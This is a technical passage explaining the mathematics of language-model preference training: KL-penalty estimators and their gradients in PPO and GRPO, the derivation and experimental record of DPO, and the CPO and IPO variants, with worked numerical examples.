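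Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. It also does not explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in experiments at Anthropic. They further claim that minimising a KL divergence accounts for the success of RLHF and that reward maximisation without it leads to degeneration. That was a fair summary of the evidence in 2022, but reinforcement learning has since worked without a KL penalty for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, so degeneration is not inevitable, at least when programs can check the answers.

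### Computing the penalty during training

Developers estimate the KL divergence from the policy's own responses. Each token y_t in a response contributes a log-ratio, log π(y_t|x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t), where y_<t is the tokens before it.

The three-token response from earlier had reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. If the policy now gives those tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the log-ratios are 0.18, 0.12 and 0.69, which add up to 0.99 nats. If the reward model scores the response 2 and β is 0.1, the penalised reward is 2 − 0.1 × 0.99 = 1.90. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual way of assigning this reward, in which each token receives its own share of the penalty and the last token also receives the reward model's score.

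Training then raises the log-probability of responses whose penalised reward is above average and lowers the log-probability of the others. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, does this while limiting the size of each update.

Some developers adjust β as they go. Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL and updated β by a rule that Lambert reproduces:

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

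If the target is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9, e would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. After 35 such updates, β has doubled. If the KL is below the target, β falls. Runs with different random seeds end up at about the same KL, which makes them easier to compare. The rule also compensates for changes in the scale of the reward.

An early version of PPO used a cruder rule that doubled or halved β. Most developers now prefer a small fixed value, and Lambert gives 0.05 as the setting in the Allen Institute's training code. Developers can also limit the KL by stopping training when it reaches a set value. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping early.

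### Three estimators

A log-ratio from one response is a noisy estimate of the KL divergence. It is negative whenever the policy gives the response a lower probability than the reference model does, although the divergence itself can never be negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, discussed less noisy alternatives. With δ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), the three common estimators are

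k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

The first is the plain log-ratio. Adding δ − 1 to it gives k3. Since δ averages exactly 1 over the policy's responses, the addition leaves the average unchanged, and it cancels much of the noise. Applied to the example policy at β = 1, the estimators have these values:

| Response | Probability under the policy | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
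| A | 0.353 | −0.68 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.274 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.373 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Average | | 0.335 | 0.419 | 0.335 |

The true divergence is 0.335 nats. k1 and k3 are unbiased, so their averages match this value, while the average of k2 is 25% too high. The standard deviation of k3 is 0.22, compared with 0.85 for k1, so k3 needs far fewer samples to give a reliable estimate.

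The advantage of k3 depends on the two models staying fairly close. Liu and colleagues show that k3's variance can become infinite when the policy rarely gives responses that the reference model gives often, because δ is then very large. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* instead reduces noise with Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard method that replaces part of a random estimate with its exact conditional average.

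### Estimators with the wrong gradient

An accurate estimate of the KL divergence is useful for monitoring a run. To restrain the policy, training needs the gradient of the divergence, and a good estimator of the value can have a useless gradient. The correct one is

∇D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) · ∇log π(y|x)]

Subtracting β · k1 from the reward, as PPO implementations usually do, produces this gradient. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, scores several responses to the same prompt against one another and instead adds the KL estimate to the loss as a separate term. That term is differentiated with the sampled responses held fixed, so its gradient leaves out how changing the policy changes which responses it generates.

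For k1, this omission removes the whole penalty. Differentiating log π − log π_ref leaves only ∇log π, since π_ref is frozen. The average of ∇log π over the policy's responses is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the loss term adds noise to the gradient without holding the policy near the reference model. For k2, differentiation gives the correct gradient even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL.

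GRPO uses k3, and the result is in between. Each version multiplies ∇log π by a different number, which depends on how far the policy has moved. In this table, a positive number lowers the response's probability and a negative one raises it:

| π/π_ref | k1 in the reward, or k2 as a loss | k3 as a loss | k1 as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −99 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
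| 10 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 1 |

The restraint from k3 has almost stopped growing by the time the policy gives a response ten times as often as the reference model does. For responses that have become rare, it can be very strong. Tang and Munos prove that the average gradient of k3 equals the gradient of the forward KL. A developer who uses k3 as a loss therefore gets the forward KL's weak restraint on new responses, probably unintentionally. In a test problem with 100 possible responses, the policy converged to the forward-KL solution rather than π*.

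The results above treat a response as a single choice, but training code usually applies the loss token by token. Tang and Munos show that even a correct token-level loss then gives only part of the gradient, because it misses how an early token can lead to text where the policy and the reference model differ more. Subtracting the summed log-ratios from the reward captures this effect, because it also penalises earlier tokens for later log-ratios.

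How much these differences matter depends on how far the policy moves from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and the correct gradient and k3 as a loss gave similar rewards at the same KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by minimising the KL between them, which was large at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 reduced it only slightly. Liu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model at β = 0.5. Using k1 as a loss gave almost the same training curves as no penalty, and k2 kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3.

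Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with four values of β, placing the k1 or k3 estimator in either the reward or the loss.

| Setting | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 as a loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
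| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 as a loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable |

The collapse with k3 in the reward makes sense because k3 is never negative. If a response has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, k3 is 6.7, and subtracting a multiple of that from the reward lowers its probability further, whereas the correct penalty would raise it.

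Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model's scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama's scores were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the sciences. Shah and colleagues compared the settings at equal β, which can give different KL, so some of the difference could come from how strongly each setting held the policy near the reference model. All of these language-model experiments used mathematics problems, and most used automatic checks as the reward. They don't show how much the choice of estimator matters with a reward model fitted to preferences, where errors in the scores give the policy more to exploit.

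Large training runs add another source of error, because the responses often come from a slightly older copy of the policy. In that case, none of the settings that Shah and colleagues compare has the correct gradient for whole responses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, derive the weights that each version of the penalty needs to correct for older samples, and find that GRPO's gradient is biased for its intended objective. Even with incorrect gradients, k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss both kept training stable when Shah and colleagues trained on older samples, whereas runs without a KL penalty became unstable.

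### Training without the penalty

The KL penalty also slows learning, which gives developers who train on checkable tasks a reason to drop it beyond the reliability of their rewards. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement. He also describes TMax, a recipe he helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal. In TMax, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

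In such work, the more pressing problem is often the gap between the policy and the copy of it that generated the data. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and the policy can change in the meantime. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Several recent recipes therefore exclude tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions, and do not limit how far the policy moves from the original model.

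Removing the penalty isn't always safe, even when automatic checks supply the reward. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue, scored by a reward model, and on programming, scored by unit tests. Without a penalty, the reward in both cases rose for a while and then dropped suddenly as the KL rose sharply. With a fixed penalty, training was stable, but both the reward and the KL levelled off early. The formula for π* predicts this levelling off, since the best policy lies at a finite distance from the reference model.

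*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) suggests that the results are mixed because staying close to the starting model preserves useful alternatives when that model is capable, but mainly prevents improvement when it is weak.

A compromise is to keep the penalty but replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. If each round reaches its best policy, it multiplies the previous policy by e^(r/β), up to normalisation. After k rounds the result is proportional to π_ref · e^(k·r/β), the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which the reward model's scores matched this prediction, but true reward was significantly higher with the resets than with a smaller β. The formula describes only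 the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion, and the route the policy takes also affects how good its responses are.

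## Direct Preference Optimization: both parts in one loss

The formula for π* gives the best policy for any reward. It also works in reverse, giving for any policy a reward that would make that policy the best one. DPO adjusts the policy until this reward fits the preference labels, so one round of training replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

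Solving the formula for the reward gave

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Developers can't compute Z(x), but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the log-odds loss and replaced π* with the policy in training, π:

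L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

This is the reward model's loss, except that the score is the implicit reward, r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], rather than the output of a scalar head. The implicit reward is positive if the policy gives the response more probability than the reference model does.

Scoring responses this way does not restrict which preferences the model can express. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, if π_ref gives every response some probability, any reward function has exactly one equivalent of this form. In the earlier three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the implicit rewards of π* are −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32. Each is lower than the original reward by log Z, which is 0.68, so the gaps between them are the same. The requirement that the policy's probabilities add up to 1 fixes this constant,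 which the labels do not determine.

Z(x) also cancels for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response, and Z(x) cancels in each choice.

### The gradient and the training loop

For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

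A gradient descent step on the DPO loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The gradient weights each pair in the same way as for a reward model.

The reference model is frozen, so it affects the gradient only through the weight, which shrinks as the policy moves away from π_ref in the direction of the label. Without the weight, every pair would count equally throughout training, and the reference model would have no effect after the start. Rafailov and colleagues tried a method of this kind, called unlikelihood training, on Reddit summaries, and it produced text that repeated "when" dozens of times.

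Training takes three steps:

1. Copy the SFT model and freeze the copy as π_ref.
2. Compute the log-probability of every chosen and rejected response under π_ref. These values never change, so developers can store them.
3. For each batch of pairs, compute the same log-probabilities under the policy, evaluate the loss and update the policy.

The policy generates no text during training, and the loss takes about ten lines of code. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, with β = 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for Reddit summaries. If developers reuse a public dataset and don't have the SFT model that wrote the responses, the team recommends first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the reference, so that the responses are at least typical of π_ref.

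### An example at β = 0.1

Suppose training has changed the log-probabilities of two responses as follows:

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −35 | +5 | 0.5 |
| Rejected | −38 | −43 | −5 | −0.5 |

The margin is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0, and the loss is −log σ(1.0) = 0.313. Before training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so every pair had a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693, whichever response the reference model favoured. The gradient weight for this pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.269.

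A margin of 1.0 means that the model predicts a 73% chance of a rater preferring the chosen response. The policy's own odds are much more extreme. It is about 3,000 (e⁸) times as likely to write the chosen response as the rejected one, whereas the reference model was about 7 (e²) times as likely to write the rejected one. With β = 0.1, raising the margin by 1 requires a shift of 10 nats in the log-odds between the two responses. With β = 0.5 it requires only 2, so the same policy would have a margin of 5, a loss of 0.007 and almost no gradient. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because a smaller shift produces the same margin.

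None of these steps measures the KL divergence, because that would require responses sampled from the policy. To measure how far a DPO policy has moved from the reference, developers have to generate responses from the policy and average their implicit rewards, which gives β times the KL. The penalty enters the loss only through the reference log-probabilities and β.

This makes the restraint less direct than in RLHF. It can vanish when all the labels for a pair agree. The margin would also be 1.0 if the chosen response had fallen to −45 and the rejected one to −53.

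### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task with a known reward. GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the results were. They generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to turn each set into six preference pairs. They then made 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, with β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and target KLs from 3 to 12 nats for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL from the reference model.

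DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL, even compared with PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, which are the true reward here. For a given KL, no policy can get a higher reward than the π* of the true reward, and PPO trained on the true scores would reach that policy if its training fully succeeded. DPO's advantage over this version of PPO must therefore be due to how well the PPO runs were optimised.

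The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Both methods started from an SFT version of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was the largest model in the study. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%, when both models always output the most probable next token. With more random sampling, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's was more stable.

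The result depended on the judge and the judge's instructions. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when told to look for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time when it wasn't.

The team then tested both policies, which had trained only on Reddit posts, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the original summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. When sampling was slightly more random, the figures were 31% and 23%. PPO had also trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts, so DPO's lead was early evidence that learning only from fixed pairs need not harm generalisation.

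On a third task, answering questions from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, the researchers could not get a public PPO model to outperform Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model they had built their DPO model from. They instead compared DPO with the best of 128 samples, chosen by a reward model, and DPO did about as well or better. These experiments were good evidence that DPO was a practical alternative to PPO for small models. They were weaker evidence that DPO was better, because two of the three comparisons depended on PPO runs that could probably have been improved.

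### Later comparisons with RLHF

A larger comparison favoured PPO. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with both methods on the same five datasets. They tested the results on 11 benchmarks and averaged the scores across six categories of skill:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
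| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset made a difference of more than six points. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Its average 2.3-point lead in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other on safety.

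Two differences between the methods could explain PPO's lead. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) distinguishes the source of the feedback from the choice of responses that receive it. DPO learns from the original labels, which cover only stored responses, while PPO learns from responses generated by the current model but depends on a reward model to judge them.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the effect of the responses by training Llama 3.1 8B with the DPO loss and varying how often they updated the copy of the policy that wrote the responses. A reward model judged answers to general instructions, and a program checked answers to mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges answers to general instructions.

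| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, responses from the starting model only | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, copy updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

With fresh responses, DPO matched GRPO on mathematics and did better on general instructions, so its loss is not the main reason ordinary DPO falls behind. For mathematics, the responses did not need to be very fresh, since updating the copy every 100 steps gave 58.9%. However, this version of DPO has to generate text and needs a reward model or automatic checker, so it loses much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

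*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that explicit preference models classified newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. RLHF's separate reward model could therefore give it an advantage even when both methods start with the same labels. The methods also differ in theory. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), every solution of the RLHF objective also solves DPO's, but DPO can have additional solutions that do not solve RLHF's.

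### Whether the equivalence depends on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that the two methods can have different objectives even in theory. Their argument concerns the chosen response's lead, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which is positive when a policy is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. From the formula for π*,

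lead under π* = lead under π_ref + (r_w − r_l)/β

With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the best policy, π*, raises the lead by 10. If the lead is −12 under the reference model, it is −2 under π*, so π* is about seven times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO's derivation assumes this never happens, and that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if π* gives every chosen response a positive lead.

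The calculation is right, but the equivalence still holds. DPO's derivation uses the change in the lead, so the sign of the lead doesn't matter. In the example, the change is 10, and σ(0.1 × 10) = 73%, which is how often raters prefer the chosen response when the reward gap is 1. The Bradley-Terry model describes what raters prefer, not what the policy is likely to write. A better response can still be less probable, because π* also depends on the reference model. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution holds whatever the sign of the lead.

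*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever some finite reward minimises the Bradley-Terry loss. For any reward r, the Bradley-Terry loss of r equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for r. Every policy with the same possible responses as π_ref is optimal for its own implicit reward. So if a policy had a lower DPO loss than the RLHF solution, its implicit reward would have a lower Bradley-Terry loss than the best reward, which is impossible. The proof holds whichever response the reference model favours, even if the raters do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

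The example shows where the disagreement comes from. This table gives the DPO loss when 73% of the labels favour the chosen response, as a reward gap of 1 implies, and when all of them do:

| Lead under the policy | Margin | Loss, 73% of labels | Loss, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −2 | 1.0 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.586 | 0.263 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.127 |

With mixed labels, the loss is lowest at a lead of −2, as in RLHF. With unanimous labels, it keeps falling as the lead grows. To prove that their condition is necessary, Yang and colleagues raise the lead slightly above its RLHF value and show that the DPO loss falls. They count only labels that favour the chosen response, as in the last column. The size of the fall does not depend on the reference model's lead, so the same argument would apply if that lead were +12 and their condition held. The argument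 shows the effect of unanimous labels, for which the Bradley-Terry loss has no finite minimum either.

The condition does show that the optimum need not rank the chosen response first, which users of both methods might overlook. Yang and colleagues make the same point about RLHF in an appendix, but describe this as the correct trade-off between reward and KL. It is equally correct for DPO. With either method, developers who find the result unacceptable can lower β or improve the reference model.

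Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO gets stuck before the lead becomes positive because its gradient weakens. The weight falls as the policy fits the label, but in the example it is still 0.23 when the lead reaches zero. If the lead had started at −47, the weight at zero would be 0.009. In that case, a reward gap of 1 would place the optimum at −37, so the weak gradient would mostly keep the policy from overshooting.

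How often π* favours the rejected response depends on the reward scale. In tests on Llama 3 8B with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues estimated that π* favoured the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs. The reference model's leads had a standard deviation of 47 nats, while training was supposed to raise them by only 0.2 nats on average. That increase implies an average reward gap of 0.02. On a log-odds scale, such a gap would mean that raters prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably not on that scale. If every gap were 2.2, which corresponds to 90% agreement, and the leads were normally distributed, π* would favour the rejected response in about 28% of pairs.

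A negative lead is also weak evidence of a bad reference model, because the lead depends partly on response length. At −0.5 nats per token, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one has a lead of about −50, whatever its quality.

### Constrained Preference Optimization

To make the policy favour the chosen responses, Yang and colleagues add γ times the average lead to the RLHF objective, where γ sets the strength of the extra term. The new objective has no simple formula for its best policy, but an approximation gives a loss close to DPO's:

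−log σ(β · (lead under π − lead under π_ref) − m)

where m = γ · (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)). The method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), therefore demands an extra margin of m from each pair. With the mixed labels from the example, the best lead rises from −2 to −2 + m/β, so any m above 0.2 makes it positive. CPO achieves this by changing the objective, and setting γ to zero gives DPO again.

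The formula for m is impractical as written because whole responses have very small probabilities. For log-probabilities of −40 and −38, the reciprocals of the two probabilities sum to about 2.7 × 10¹⁷. With γ = 0.25, the value in the main experiments, the gradient weight would stay at almost exactly 1, as in unlikelihood training. Yang and colleagues also describe a version with a constant margin, and the experiments presumably used that or rescaled probabilities.

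A second version, E-CPOC, requires the lead to be at least a positive value γ. The reward gaps are unknown, so E-CPOC adds enough margin to reach γ even if they are zero. For the pair with a reference lead of −12 and a reward gap of 1, setting γ to 1 would produce a lead of about 11. Yang and colleagues proved guarantees for this version but did not test it.

In tests on Llama 3 8B, CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The difference was larger when the researchers damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. CPO then scored between 24% and 28% on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO between 15% and 17%. A newer judge model scored these runs, and the paper gives no DPO result for the undamaged reference model under that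 judge, so it is unclear how much the damage lowered DPO's score.

Another comparison casts doubt on the explanation for CPO's advantage. Yang and colleagues ran DPO with every negative reference lead set to zero, which guarantees that the optimum favours the chosen response. This version scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. Both methods satisfy the condition that was supposed to explain CPO's advantage, so most of the gap between them must come from some other effect of the added margin.

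## Why one-sided labels can cancel the KL penalty

If every label for a pair favours the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy favours that response more strongly. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so nearly all their pairs are one-sided. Azar and colleagues argue that the KL penalty can then fail to keep the policy close to the reference model, however large β is. They propose the Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) loss, which sets a finite target for how strongly the policy should favour the preferred response in each pair.

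### Infinite reward gaps

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, the reference model gives each of them 50%, and 80% of raters prefer A. The reward gap is the log-odds of 80%, which is 1.386, so the best policy has log-odds of 1.386/β in favour of A. This policy gives A 80% of the time at β = 1 and 53% of the time at β = 10.

If all raters prefer A to B, the fitted reward gap is infinite, and it stays infinite when divided by β. The best policy therefore never gives B. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it is finite. If the reference model gives A and B half the time each, never giving B adds only 0.693 nats to the divergence.

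RLHF has the same problem as DPO, since both in effect maximise the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. On this scale, an improvement from 99% to 99.6% counts as much as one from 50% to 73%.

Large groups of raters rarely agree completely, but small samples of their labels often do. If 80% of raters prefer A, a single label gives A an observed win rate of 100% four times in five and 0% otherwise. Three labels are unanimous for A 51% of the time and for B about 1% of the time. Even ten labels are unanimous for A 11% of the time.

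*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of how one label can damage a reward model. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the best fit to the labels places it infinitely far above the first, despite the 1,000 other comparisons, and a policy trained on those rewards converges to the wrong response.

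### Replacing log-odds with win rates

Azar and colleagues describe a family of objectives, called ΨPO, in which developers choose how much a given preference probability is worth:

maximise E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that generated the responses in the dataset, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Choosing Ψ(p) = log(p/(1−p)) gives the RLHF objective. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that y is preferred to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, and the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

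IPO uses Ψ(p) = p, the identity function. A response's reward is then its win rate, the probability that a rater prefers it to a random response from μ. Win rates exist even when preferences form cycles, so IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry model. Win rates also lie between 0 and 1, so any two differ by at most 1, and the best policy can shift the log-odds between two responses by at most 1/β.

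In the example with unanimous raters, suppose μ also gives A and B 50% each. Half the time, A is compared with B and always wins. The other half, it is compared with another copy of A and wins 50% of the time. Its win rate is 0.75, and B's is 0.25. The best policy therefore produces A with probability σ(0.5/β). If 80% of raters prefer A, the win rates are 0.65 and 0.35, and the probability of A is σ(0.3/β).

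| β | RLHF or DPO, 80% prefer A | RLHF or DPO, all prefer A | IPO, 80% prefer A | IPO, all prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.535 | 1 | 0.507 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.993 |

With IPO, mistaking an 80% preference for a unanimous one changes the result only slightly, and β controls the policy in both cases.

A response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with, so IPO's best policy depends on which responses the dataset contains. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of IPO that draws both responses from the current policy. Its optimum is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where each is scored by its win rate against the other minus a KL penalty. At the equilibrium, changing either policy alone cannot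 raise that policy's score.

### The IPO loss

Azar and colleagues turn this objective into a loss for training on pairs. Let h(y, y′) be the change in the log-odds of response y over response y′ since the start of training. In DPO, β · h(y, y′) is the difference between the implicit rewards of y and y′.

For the best policy, h(y, y′) equals the difference between the win rates of y and y′, divided by β. Minimising the squared error between these two quantities would therefore find this policy, but datasets contain labels, not win rates.

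Azar and colleagues prove that the labels are sufficient if y and y′ are independent draws from μ. Replacing the difference in win rates with a label, 1 if y won and 0 if it lost, changes the average loss only by a constant. Each pair then contributes two terms. With the chosen response first, the target for h is 1/β. With the rejected response first, the target is 0. Adding the two squared errors gives

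(h − 1/β)² + h² = 2(h − 1/(2β))² + constant

where h now means h(y_w, y_l). Dropping the constants leaves the IPO loss:

L(π) = (1/N) Σ (h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))²

The target for h is 1/(2β), which corresponds to a margin of 0.5 in DPO's implicit rewards. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. In the earlier DPO example with the same β, training had moved the log-odds between the two responses by 10 nats. DPO would keep increasing that shift, whereas IPO would reduce it to 5. If 80% of the labels favour one response and 20% favour the other, the targets of +5 and −5 average to 3 nats.

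The proof assumes that both responses come from the same distribution. Datasets that take the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model violate this assumption. The IPO loss still has a finite target on such data, but minimising it no longer gives the policy with the best trade-off between win rate and KL. IPO also controls only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, so both responses can become less likely at once.

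### Experiments with three and four responses

Azar and colleagues compared the two losses experimentally on a policy with one adjustable number per response, rather than on a language model. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The researchers trained the policy for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

In the main experiment, the data contain three labels: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. DPO converged to always giving A at every β tested. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when β was large. Its loss has these optima for the three labels:

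| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.333 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.321 | 0.230 |
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |

C never wins in these data, so DPO reduces its probability to zero. Azar and colleagues expect this to happen often with real data, because a response that appears only once or twice may never win a comparison, even if it is fairly good. The run they present for this case leaves C out of the data, which is a different problem.

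Azar and colleagues also tried four responses with more complicated preferences. The first beat the second 99% of the time but lost to each of the others 75% of the time. The fourth beat every other response 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first, which they attribute to the 99% figure. However, when every pair is equally common, the log-odds loss ranks responses by their total wins, which puts the fourth response first, so DPO's result may have depended on how they sampled the pairs.

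### Shared parameters and early stopping

A language model differs from these small policies in ways that could keep the gaps finite. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeated the three-response experiment with six losses and confirmed that the logistic loss drives the policy to a single response while the squared loss does not. But they argue that the logistic loss should behave reasonably well in practice, because preferences are almost never deterministic. That is true of raters as a group, but it doesn't help if the dataset records only one rater's choice for each pair. Their summarisation tests are better evidence, because the losses performed about equally well once β was tuned for each.

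A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can't adjust each pair separately. Suppose developers train only the last layer. If no setting of its weights orders every pair correctly, the pairs the model gets wrong limit the size of the weights. The DPO loss then has a finite minimum, and doubling β halves the change in log-odds at that minimum. If some setting does order every pair correctly, scaling up those weights always lowers the loss, so the KL penalty again fails to limit them. For IPO, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that training the last layer against a uniform reference model is a least-squares problem whose solution is proportional to 1/(2β). The weights therefore stay finite whether or not the model can order every pair correctly.

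Large models are probably closer to the case where every pair can be ordered correctly. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note that a policy can have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs, and that each pair usually has only one or a few labels. They write that β can slow training but "cannot alter the final destination".

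DPO approaches that limit slowly, and developers stop training long before reaching it. Consider two responses with one parameter each, trained by plain gradient descent on labels that all agree. The gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so reaching a margin of 4.6 takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 2.2. β also still affects how far the log-odds have shifted when training stops. If a run is long enough to shift them by 6.9 nats at β = 1, the same number of steps shifts them by 22 nats at β = 0.1 and by 1.2 nats at β = 10. Raising β a hundredfold therefore reduces the shift 19-fold, whereas it would reduce the best policy's shift a hundredfold if the reward gap were fixed and finite.

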